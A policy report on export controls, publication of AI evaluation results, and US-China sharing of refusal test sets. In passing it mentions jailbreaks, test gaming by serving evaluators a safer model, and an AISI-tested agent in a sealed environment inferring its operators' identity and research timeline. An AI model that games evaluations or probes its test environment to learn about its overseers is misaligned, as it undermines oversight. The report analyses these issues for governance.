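US practice is less clear. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI had published more than 40 by then. This is a second-hand account, and CAISI's later conduct does not fit a complete ban. It released a 21-page report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. The ban may have applied only to American models, officials may have relaxed it, or the account may be wrong.

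Even a secretive government has reason to publish assessments of Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download and test the models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a private model released in February. The assessment could help criminals choose a model, but it could also alert companies' security staff, who had fewer other ways to find out, that these abilities were now free to everyone four months after Opus 4.6's release.

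A government has more reason to withhold results for unreleased American models. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. A rival could not otherwise obtain those results, and could use a high score to decide which company to break into. The same concern may explain why the Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models used for comparison, though the testers did not say so.

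### What laboratories publish

The leading laboratories publish test results in the reports, often called system cards, that accompany new models. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in such reports or in their risk management plans. Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its evaluations, except for sensitive details.

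*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) finds that many of these reports leave out details that are not sensitive. A company may give a model's score with its safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak. Or it may change a public benchmark without explaining how. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. That made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the new scores with the old ones unless they know exactly what changed.

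McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a reporting standard, and very little of the information it covers would help anyone make a weapon. That information includes the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the performance of human experts. It also includes what result would have shown that the model was dangerous, or that it wasn't.

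Under the standard, a report should include an example question and the model's response, which could be dangerous to publish. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues would let the company withhold the details if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and includes that body's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but no longer has to rely on the company alone.

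Cryptography might reduce the need for trust a little further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that one fixed model got a particular score on a particular test while keeping the weights and training data secret, though the proof would not show that the test questions were good.

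### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control information about weaknesses in software, and had to change the rules.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on new controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program follow an outsider's instructions. Almost any working attack fits this description, so the members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself.

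The last item alarmed security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it, because otherwise the company may not believe him or know what to repair. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

The Commerce Department proposed a US version of the controls in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Companies with offices in several countries feared that their own engineers would be unable to discuss a flaw with one another. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because Japan's version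 of the rules was difficult to comply with.

The department did not implement its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. The US version, with these exemptions and a licence exception for many other security exports, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

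The exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. A researcher may send an explanation of a flaw to the manufacturer, but the exemption does not cover selling the same explanation to a spyware company. A control based only on the explanation's content could not distinguish the two cases.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

Reporting a model's weakness is like reporting a software flaw in several ways. The person who finds a jailbreak usually can't repair the model, and may live in another country. The prompt that shows the developer the problem would also show an attacker how to exploit it. If the model is hosted, the developer can protect every user by changing the service, as Anthropic did after the bypass that led to the June 2026 order. A licensing process that took longer than the repair would only leave users exposed.

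The comparison is weaker for open-weight models. Their developers can fix the next version, but nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. The Wassenaar exemption is written for cases where someone is responsible for the repair, and there may be no such person for those copies. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a report to one developer may also describe a weakness in its competitors' products.

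Some findings concern a model's skills rather than its flaws. If a model can attack a web browser because it is very good at programming, its developer can limit who uses that skill but can't easily remove it without making the model a worse programmer. Maple and colleagues add that a benchmark compares many systems in public, whereas an ordinary vulnerability report describes one defect. Once a manufacturer has repaired a defect, it can let the researcher publish, but no repair would make it safe to publish a list of the models most willing to help with a chemical weapon.

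Few reports of jailbreaks would need such an exemption today, but the existing entry for intrusion software could cover some test transcripts. Suppose a model develops an attack that exploits an unpublished browser flaw and writes out each step. The evaluator may send that transcript to the browser's developer under the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. Sending it to a foreign testing institute to compare two models is less clearly exempt, because the institute is not responsible for fixing the browser. The evaluator might need the licence exception or a licence to do so.

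If a government added an entry for information about defeating AI safeguards, it would need to write exemptions at the same time for official testers, the company whose model failed the test, and the developers of other affected models.

### Openness and the evidence of harm

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need evaluation results to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that early results give society time to prepare. They also cite other companies that controlled the evidence about their own products, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

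Pannu (2025) cited published VCT results in a written statement to Congress in December 2025 as evidence that some language models now outperform expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners with computer-based biology, defends its own publication by arguing that concealing the evidence would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to manage it. The paper presents totals and omits practical instructions.

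The case for restriction is that thieves could use scores to choose which model to steal, and criminals could follow instructions in transcripts. For scores, the argument is mostly hypothetical. Harm would be hard to detect, since an attacker who chose a model from a published table would leave no sign of it. Maple and colleagues focus on the worst realistic case, which is sensible for an irreversible decision but is not evidence that published scores have caused harm. Publication also damages the tests themselves, which is easier to observe because evaluators can compare scores on public and secret questions.

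The evidence about working attacks is much clearer. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency. One exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix. In May the WannaCry worm used that tool to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Announcing only that Windows had a serious flaw would have done far less damage.

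The agency had kept that tool secret, apparently for years, and lost control of it anyway. AI evaluators who collect jailbreaks and dangerous transcripts could have them stolen too, and the systems they test may also reveal more than the evaluators expect. In April 2026 AISI described running an AI agent inside a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

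## Can rivals share test sets and results to build confidence?

Export controls restrict access to items, whereas confidence-building measures involve rivals sharing information so that they are less likely to misjudge one another. A government can impose an export control without its rival's consent, but most confidence-building measures work only if both sides take part. Governments have often used the two together. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union through COCOM, while the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about naval exercises.

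### Cold War origins

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces how these measures developed. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and let others observe them, both on a voluntary basis. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

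Moving from voluntary notices to routine inspections therefore took fifteen years. People who propose similar measures for AI also hope to start small. Their task is harder, because an inspector can count tanks but can't tell what a model can do by looking at the computers that run it.

States also disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. Puscas describes United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in which governments with very different aims all supported such measures. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted them to complement a binding treaty, not replace one. Türkiye wanted to prioritise them as a first step, and Britain argued that a treaty could not adequately serve the same purpose. Each government's view of the measures matched its existing position on a treaty, so governments that all support "confidence-building" may still disagree a lot. Puscas found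 that they had not discussed at length what the measures would contain for AI. She also stresses that the parties must develop and apply the procedures jointly, which counts against a test that one side writes and sends to the other.

### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop to produce more specific proposals. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, have the same main title as Puscas's report. They list these measures:

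- crisis hotlines between governments
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards and similar public documents
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint red teaming, in which people from several organisations probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and table-top exercises that simulate a crisis
- sharing datasets and evaluations

The last measure the workshop proposed was sharing refusal datasets, which contain requests that a model should decline for safety or ethical reasons, such as one for help with a poison. A laboratory can use them to train its model or to test whether it refuses. Small laboratories would gain the most, because they can't afford to hire many outside experts to write the requests. Shoker and colleagues suggest that the datasets could cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, as long as the material is legal to share.

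The laboratories would start by sharing information that is public but sometimes hard to find. This adds relatively little risk and would give them practice before the stakes rise. If future models start to discover new toxic compounds, a useful refusal dataset might have to describe things that nobody has published. This is a good argument for starting early, but somebody would still have to screen the shared data, because a collection of scattered public facts saves a poisoner the trouble of finding them.

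The participants also noted that many laboratories test their models only on information that is not controlled, to avoid breaking the US arms-export rules (ITAR). These laboratories may therefore learn least about the most dangerous subjects. The participants added that refusals cover only dangers that people already know about.

States may also have little reason to take part. Some participants suggested that states that accept monitoring should get access to testing facilities, and later to shared data, as a reward. Shoker and colleagues concede that this may not tempt the United States or China, which have plenty of data. None of the organisations named in the proceedings is Chinese, so the list mostly reflects what Western specialists thought a rival might accept.

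### One test, two laboratories

Suppose a laboratory in California and another in Shanghai each offer a chat model to the public. They want a common test of whether the models refuse dangerous chemistry requests, and each laboratory has written 200 such requests. They could share the requests, share only their scores, exchange methods, or give everything to a third party that both trust.

| What they share | What the rival learns | What the rival can verify | What might need a US licence |
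|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which subjects and steps the authors consider dangerous | Whether the questions are any good, and how both public models answer them | Questions with controlled details |
| Scores only | A claimed refusal rate | Nothing, from the score alone | Probably nothing |
| Methods | How the other side words, grades and repeats its tests | Whether two scores mean the same thing | Grading notes with controlled chemistry |
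| Everything, but only with a third party | Total scores | That one version of the model earned its score | Controlled questions or answers sent to the third party |

Test questions are more sensitive when they are realistic. Someone making a nerve agent would name the ingredients, the conditions and the step that went wrong, so a good test should include requests like that. Nerve agents are on the US Munitions List, so unpublished details required to produce them could be technical data under the ITAR, and the State Department's policy is to refuse such exports to China. The California laboratory would have to remove those requests, much as Li and colleagues removed sensitive questions from WMDP.

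If the remaining requests contain only public information, the laboratory could publish the whole set, and the Shanghai laboratory could download it. Publishing it avoids most licensing problems, including any that would arise if the Shanghai laboratory were on the Entity List, but it also gives the requests to everyone else.

Either laboratory could then train its model on the questions. This does less damage to a refusal test than to a knowledge test, because a model trained to refuse 200 dangerous requests will at least refuse those. But it may not learn to refuse other requests on the same subject. To check for this, the California laboratory could hold back some requests, as SecureBio does with its private tasks, and compare the refusal rates on the shared and private sets. The laboratories would also need some harmless chemistry questions, since a model that refuses everything would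 otherwise get a perfect score.

Laboratories can easily share scores, but they can also easily invent them. If the Shanghai laboratory reports that its model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, the California laboratory can't tell from that number which version was tested or who graded the answers. But the model is public, so the California laboratory can test it with its own requests. Suppose it sends 60 and the model answers 15. If the true refusal rate were 95 per cent, the chance of the model answering 15 or more would be less than one in a million. Whether this contradicts the reported rate depends on the 60 requests being about as difficult as the original ones, which is hard to establish if neither laboratory has seen the other's questions.

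**Methods** matter because two honest laboratories can get very different scores from the same answers. A model might refuse 150 of the 200 requests, answer 10 in full, and decline the other 40 while giving a useful hint. A laboratory that counts the hints as refusals would report a refusal rate of 95 per cent, and one that doesn't would report 75. If they had not exchanged grading rules, each might accuse the other of lying. Puscas describes a similar concern about cyber conflict. In 2013 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to share lists of their national cyber terms, because they had no agreed terminology and saw a risk of misunderstanding.

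The workshop suggested that governments could disclose some of their procedures, which would reveal even less. A government could name the officials who approve worrying AI systems, or define which abilities require extra approval. A rival would learn how seriously the government takes the risk without seeing any test questions.

A third party could run all 400 requests on both models and report only the totals. Neither laboratory would see the other's questions, so neither could train on them. The third party would have to employ chemists and protect a collection of material that both laboratories consider too sensitive to exchange. If it were outside the United States or employed foreigners, sending it controlled questions, or controlled answers from the California model, might require a licence.

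A suitable body would be hard to find. Two groups at the workshop independently compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an analogy that Shoker and colleagues call "potentially problematic". Rivals might at least reduce suspicion by borrowing from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft. A laboratory could similarly inspect the testing software first, or run it on its own computers while the testers watched.

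The two laboratories would probably do best to exchange methods first and then publish a small set of questions based on public information. Each could keep some questions private and try them on the other's public model. They could do all this without a new institution and probably without a licence.

### Would the test improve the rival's model?

Critics of such exchanges worry that a rival will use what it learns to build better models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of joint safety research. The research could advance dangerous AI abilities generally, or help the rival more than it helps the leader. It could expose sensitive information, since tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities can involve national-security information. It could also give a partner an opportunity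 to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that ways of verifying claims about AI and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. This supports exchanging methods before test questions. However, they compare the risks of different areas and do not try to measure the benefits, so the areas they consider suitable are relatively safe but may not be the most useful.

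Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic about separating safety from performance. They argue that a model can become more capable without becoming safer, so laboratories can share safety work while limiting access to research that improves performance. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful.

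Shoker and colleagues seem mostly right about refusals. Training on 200 chemistry refusals makes a model less helpful to a poisoner without improving its chemistry. It may also make the rival's product easier to sell, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of a safer model. A test of chemical skill with an answer key is more dangerous to share, because a rival could train its model to do well on it. The California laboratory could therefore share its refusal test and keep its skill tests private.

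Sharing a safeguard with an enemy has a precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited if neither had an accidental nuclear explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A refusal dataset made from public information meets both conditions fairly well.

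The comparison also shows a limit of refusal tests. A permissive action link couldn't stop the Soviet leadership from using its own weapons, and refusals similarly restrain a company's customers but not a government that has its own copy of the model. A good score could reassure Washington that a hosted Chinese chatbot won't readily help a terrorist make poison gas, but it would provide no information about the model the Chinese army uses.

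### Could the rival fake the results?

Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders have trouble verifying system cards. The cards often describe a base model, before the developer adds safeguards, while the public gets a later version. A rival government might also exaggerate a model's abilities to deter an attack, or under-report them to avoid alarming its neighbours. Shoker and colleagues therefore want joint red teaming to back up what the cards claim.

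Even a live test can be misleading. A company that knows which accounts belong to the testers could give them a more cautious version of the model, much as Volkswagen cheated in its emissions tests. Testing through ordinary customer accounts makes this harder, although a company's terms of use may forbid it. Neither approach can test a model the company has not released.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests and so helped their governments reach arms-control agreements. But nuclear rivals had an advantage, because an underground explosion shakes the earth whether or not the government admits to it. A model running on a closed network gives off no comparable signal of what it can do.

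The risk of faking is therefore a serious reason not to rely on shared scores, but a much weaker reason not to share questions and methods. If the Shanghai laboratory deliberately sent 200 poor questions, a chemist in California would notice.

### Testing among allies

The known examples of governments testing AI models together have so far been between allies. Bucknall and colleagues contrast a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes with the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union declared shared aims but undertook no joint work. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 the same two governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but no Chinese government body was a partner in the test.

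These exercises show that two governments can agree on tests and publish a common result. They provide little evidence that rivals could do so, since the US and UK already share far more sensitive intelligence.

American and Chinese scientists have more experience of working together than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, and China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. If the researchers intend to publish, the fundamental-research exclusion may cover much of what they exchange. A refusal test written by university chemists in both countries might therefore be easier to arrange than one written by officials.

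### The US–China dialogue

The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a regular dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A shared test of whether models refuse harmful requests would suit that aim, since refusals are meant to stop customers from misusing a model.

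The governments announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. The statements establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a session in September, although some reports described the November talks as the first.

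The incident channel was the more concrete promise, but according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), neither government said which incidents would trigger it or what information they would share. The 2023 workshop had also been unable to settle what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents first, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger.

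Setting up a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues report one researcher's explanation that Chinese officials fear blame for a mistake more than they value a chance to calm a crisis.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips. China opposed the rule, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and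 Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The main AI result of the talks between Trump and Xi was an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough. By late November, neither government appears to have announced exchanging any testing practices, let alone test questions or results.

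Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he expects that talking could itself build some confidence. An exchange of testing methods would fit within that limit, because it would leave the chip controls in place and neither government would have to show the other any dangerous test questions. Bessent said he expected such an exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

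## Do other governments control the same artefacts?

China and the United States moved in opposite directions on AI export rules in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October China proposed to require licences for exporting the weights of its most advanced models. One proposed threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the figure the United States had used in 4E091. A month later the United States released the rule that abolishes 4E091. The European Union and Britain appear to have no entry that names AI models or training data, and apply their general rules instead.

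### China's existing rules

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or allows only with a licence. A separate regime controls dual-use technologies, according to the official announcement of the catalogue's July 2025 revision. The translation in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows that the catalogue already named some AI artefacts, including datasets.

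China bans exports of its geodetic, satellite, gravity and elevation databases. It restricts exports of Chinese text and handwriting collections for character recognition, AI interfaces designed for Chinese and minority languages, technology for finding software vulnerabilities, and systems that recommend content to users. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to its export controls in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US assets.

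The catalogue also bans exports of the technique for making Xuan paper, which calligraphers use. Inclusion in the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government considers a technology dangerous, since the government may only want to keep something valuable in China.

Other laws restrict data. Under rules of March 2024, a Chinese company generally needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad personal information about more than a million people, sensitive personal information about more than 10,000, or "important data". Sending human genetic material abroad requires separate approval. Sending genetic information requires at least a report to the authorities, and a security review if it includes the genomes of more than 500 people. The American bulk-data rule has a lower threshold, 100 genomes, but applies to only six countries, while the Chinese rules apply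 to every destination.

### The October 2026 proposal

China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that exporters could not send abroad and 17 that would need a licence.

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter article, examines in detail:

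- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations.

The first test would currently cover nothing, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. The second would cover four Chinese models, including Kimi K3. Counting all the parameters avoids the difficulty that sparse models cause for a computing threshold, but a developer can stay under the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

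The third test has no fixed number, so it will not become obsolete as training gets cheaper. It also gives evaluation results legal effect, because a model's ranking at the time of export can determine whether its weights need a licence. But the draft does not name a ranking body, and the rankings that count include those for safety, training efficiency and usage. A mediocre model could therefore need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe. A developer might respond by keeping its models off public leaderboards, which would leave everyone else knowing less about them.

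"Core technology" includes weights, source code, architecture, saved versions of a model from partway through training, and methods for training a model or running it faster. 4E091 covered only the weights. If Mertens and colleagues are right that developers differ greatly in efficiency, the Chinese entry would also protect the methods that explain some of the difference. Other entries cover the design of AI chips and the software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

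### Controlling a model because of its data

The draft also classifies some models by their training data. Developers could not export a model they had trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. They would need a licence for one trained on "important data", which The Straits Times describes as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a narrower and more sensitive category.

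Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the data need not leave China. The American bulk-data rule covers a model only if the model can disclose the records. If a Chinese company trained a model on military location records that counted as important data, the Chinese draft could cover the model even if it had learned only general patterns and could not reproduce any of the records.

A model can be exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data. If the government counted tokens, a developer with 1.7 × 10¹³ training tokens could include 17 billion tokens of important data, more than fifty times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. The percentage alone would be a loose limit, but the developer would also have to show that the data had not substantially improved the model's core research abilities in the field concerned, that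 it had taken security measures, and that the model did not reproduce the data. Testing whether the model reproduces the data is easier than testing whether the data improved its abilities, which would ideally involve training a second model without the data.

### Publishing weights under the Chinese proposal

China's proposal is almost the reverse of the order that the US government sent Anthropic in June, which restricted foreigners' access to two hosted models. China would control the transfer of a large model's weights but leave access through an API, a website or an app outside the large-model controls, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted by the Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026). Copying a restricted model to a data centre abroad would count as an export even if the developer owns the data centre, though in that case the developer might get a licence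 automatically.

China would also treat publication differently. Under the American rules, posting a file for everyone generally takes it outside the regulations. The Chinese draft excludes AI technology that is already public, but *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that this does not cover a first release. A developer would therefore need a licence to post the weights of a restricted model.

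The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, which it says would in effect let developers export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. It also promises easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Neither promise would help a developer whose model was in a banned category. Even an automatic licence would tell the government about a release in advance, and the government could later stop issuing such licences automatically. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can cut off open models, though it is not doing so now.

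A registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed and, if it is, register the export with the ministry beforehand. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account affiliated with state media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. National Law Review describes registration as a filing, not an approval, so completing it does not mean that the government judged their models safe to release.

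Companies may already be changing what they release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter article from August, discusses a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met leading developers to consider limits on foreign access. The article suggested watching for developers withholding weights they would once have published, and for open models with deliberately reduced abilities. Both had appeared by mid-November. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models.

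The proposal is only one possible cause. Alibaba had already kept a top model private by April, apparently for commercial reasons. Developers also had reasons to worry about misuse. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The final rules may differ from the draft. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

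### The European Union and Britain

The EU's main export control law is its 2021 dual-use regulation. All member states apply the same control list, which combines the controls governments have agreed in Wassenaar and the other multilateral regimes, but each state issues its own licences. Britain has kept a very similar list since leaving the EU.

Entry 4A004 sounds the most like AI because it includes "neural computers", which are devices whose hardware can adjust the strength of connections between many small components. Ordinary AI models make those adjustments in software on general-purpose chips, so the entry does not cover them. SIPRI proposes adding entries for particular AI systems at EU level, which suggests that the list does not already include them.

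A European exporter therefore has to connect a file to some other listed item, using much the same "specially designed" and "required" tests as an American exporter. The Wassenaar munitions list has separate entries for military software (ML21) and military technology (ML22), so the labelled images for a missile seeker would probably need a licence in France or the UK too. Public material and basic research are excluded, much as they are under American rules, and software that anyone can buy at retail without restrictions is generally exempt.

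Emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export in both places, as does putting it where someone abroad can download it. Neither has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Munich can usually show a controlled file to a Brazilian colleague in the next office without an export licence.

End-use controls can cover files that no control-list entry describes. The EU's military end-use control is fairly narrow. It applies to embargoed destinations, and mainly to items that will go into listed military equipment or help to make it. It may not cover a general language model that an army uses to summarise intercepted messages, because the model is not built into a weapon. The EU also controls unlisted cyber-surveillance items intended for repression or serious human rights abuses. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines treat some facial-recognition technology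 as potentially covered by this control.

In 2022, Britain widened its military end-use control so that it can cover unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and added China to those destinations. The wider control applies only when the government informs the exporter, so it resembles the American is-informed letter.

| Artefact | China's existing rules | China's October 2026 proposal | EU and Britain |
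|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No entry for large general models | Licence for leading models; ban on those trained on core data | No named entry; general rules for software and technology |
| Training data | Some language and mapping data listed; separate laws on important, personal and genetic data | Core or important data can make the trained model controlled | Controlled if "required" for a listed item; separate privacy law |
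| Algorithms and code | Recommendation, speech and vulnerability-finding technology | Also training methods, agents and cluster software | Controlled if connected to a listed item |
| Test results | No named entry | No named entry, but a top-ten ranking can trigger a licence for the model | No named entry; details of working attacks may be covered |

### Why governments find it hard to agree

The Wassenaar members all use the term "specially designed" but have not agreed on a single interpretation of it. Suppose a company sells one recognition network for both border cameras and drones. An official in one country might control it because it lets the drone find targets, while an official in another, applying the same entry, might release it because most of the customers are civilian. If the company has offices in both countries, it has a reason to export from the more lenient one.

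The members also decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members have struggled to add new technologies to the shared lists. Britain and several EU states responded with national controls on items such as quantum computers, and the EU added many of these items to its common list in 2025. Like-minded governments could adopt similar controls for AI, but they would first have to agree on what they were trying to prevent.

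For weapons of mass destruction, states have agreed on which uses deserve special caution. Treaties ban or restrict the weapons, and a licensing officer who learns that a model will help to make nerve agent knows to refuse. For conventional weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the Geneva Conventions require states to consider whether an export could contribute to grave abuses, but they don't specify which uses of AI deserve special caution. SIPRI finds that states have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, target-selection software and software that advises commanders without turning any of this into an export rule. One government may therefore consider a target-selection system like Lavender exceptionally dangerous, while another treats it as ordinary military software.

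The United States sometimes pressures other countries instead of reaching agreement with them. Because it considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, its November chip rule requires licences for advanced chips going there, with an exception for certain US companies. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Pressure can work for chips, which a few companies make with American technology, but a government has much less leverage over a dataset that a foreign university collected.

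### Enforcement after the file has gone

Customs officers can't stop a file at the border, so governments depend on exporters to control their own transfers, and then check whether they did. SIPRI divides this into internal compliance systems, audits and digital forensics.

Suppose a French company holds the infrared images from the missile example. Its compliance system would record how it classified each file, limit who could open the folder, log every download and keep copies of its licences. An auditor could choose twenty transfers from the logs and ask for the licence that covered each one. If the company had no licence for one of them, investigators could search its servers and laptops for deleted emails, cloud uploads and other copies.

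Investigators can identify an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. But changing one number in a set of weights changes the hash, and so does quantisation. Investigators would then have to compare the weights themselves, or look for unusual answers that both the original model and the suspected copy give.

This kind of enforcement works best on companies that expect to stay in business, because they have records to inspect and licences to lose. It works badly on an engineer who copies a folder on his last day and moves abroad, and on small laboratories that, as SIPRI notes, may not realise they are exporters. Even a successful investigation usually ends in a penalty without recovering the file.

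### Testing SIPRI's proposals

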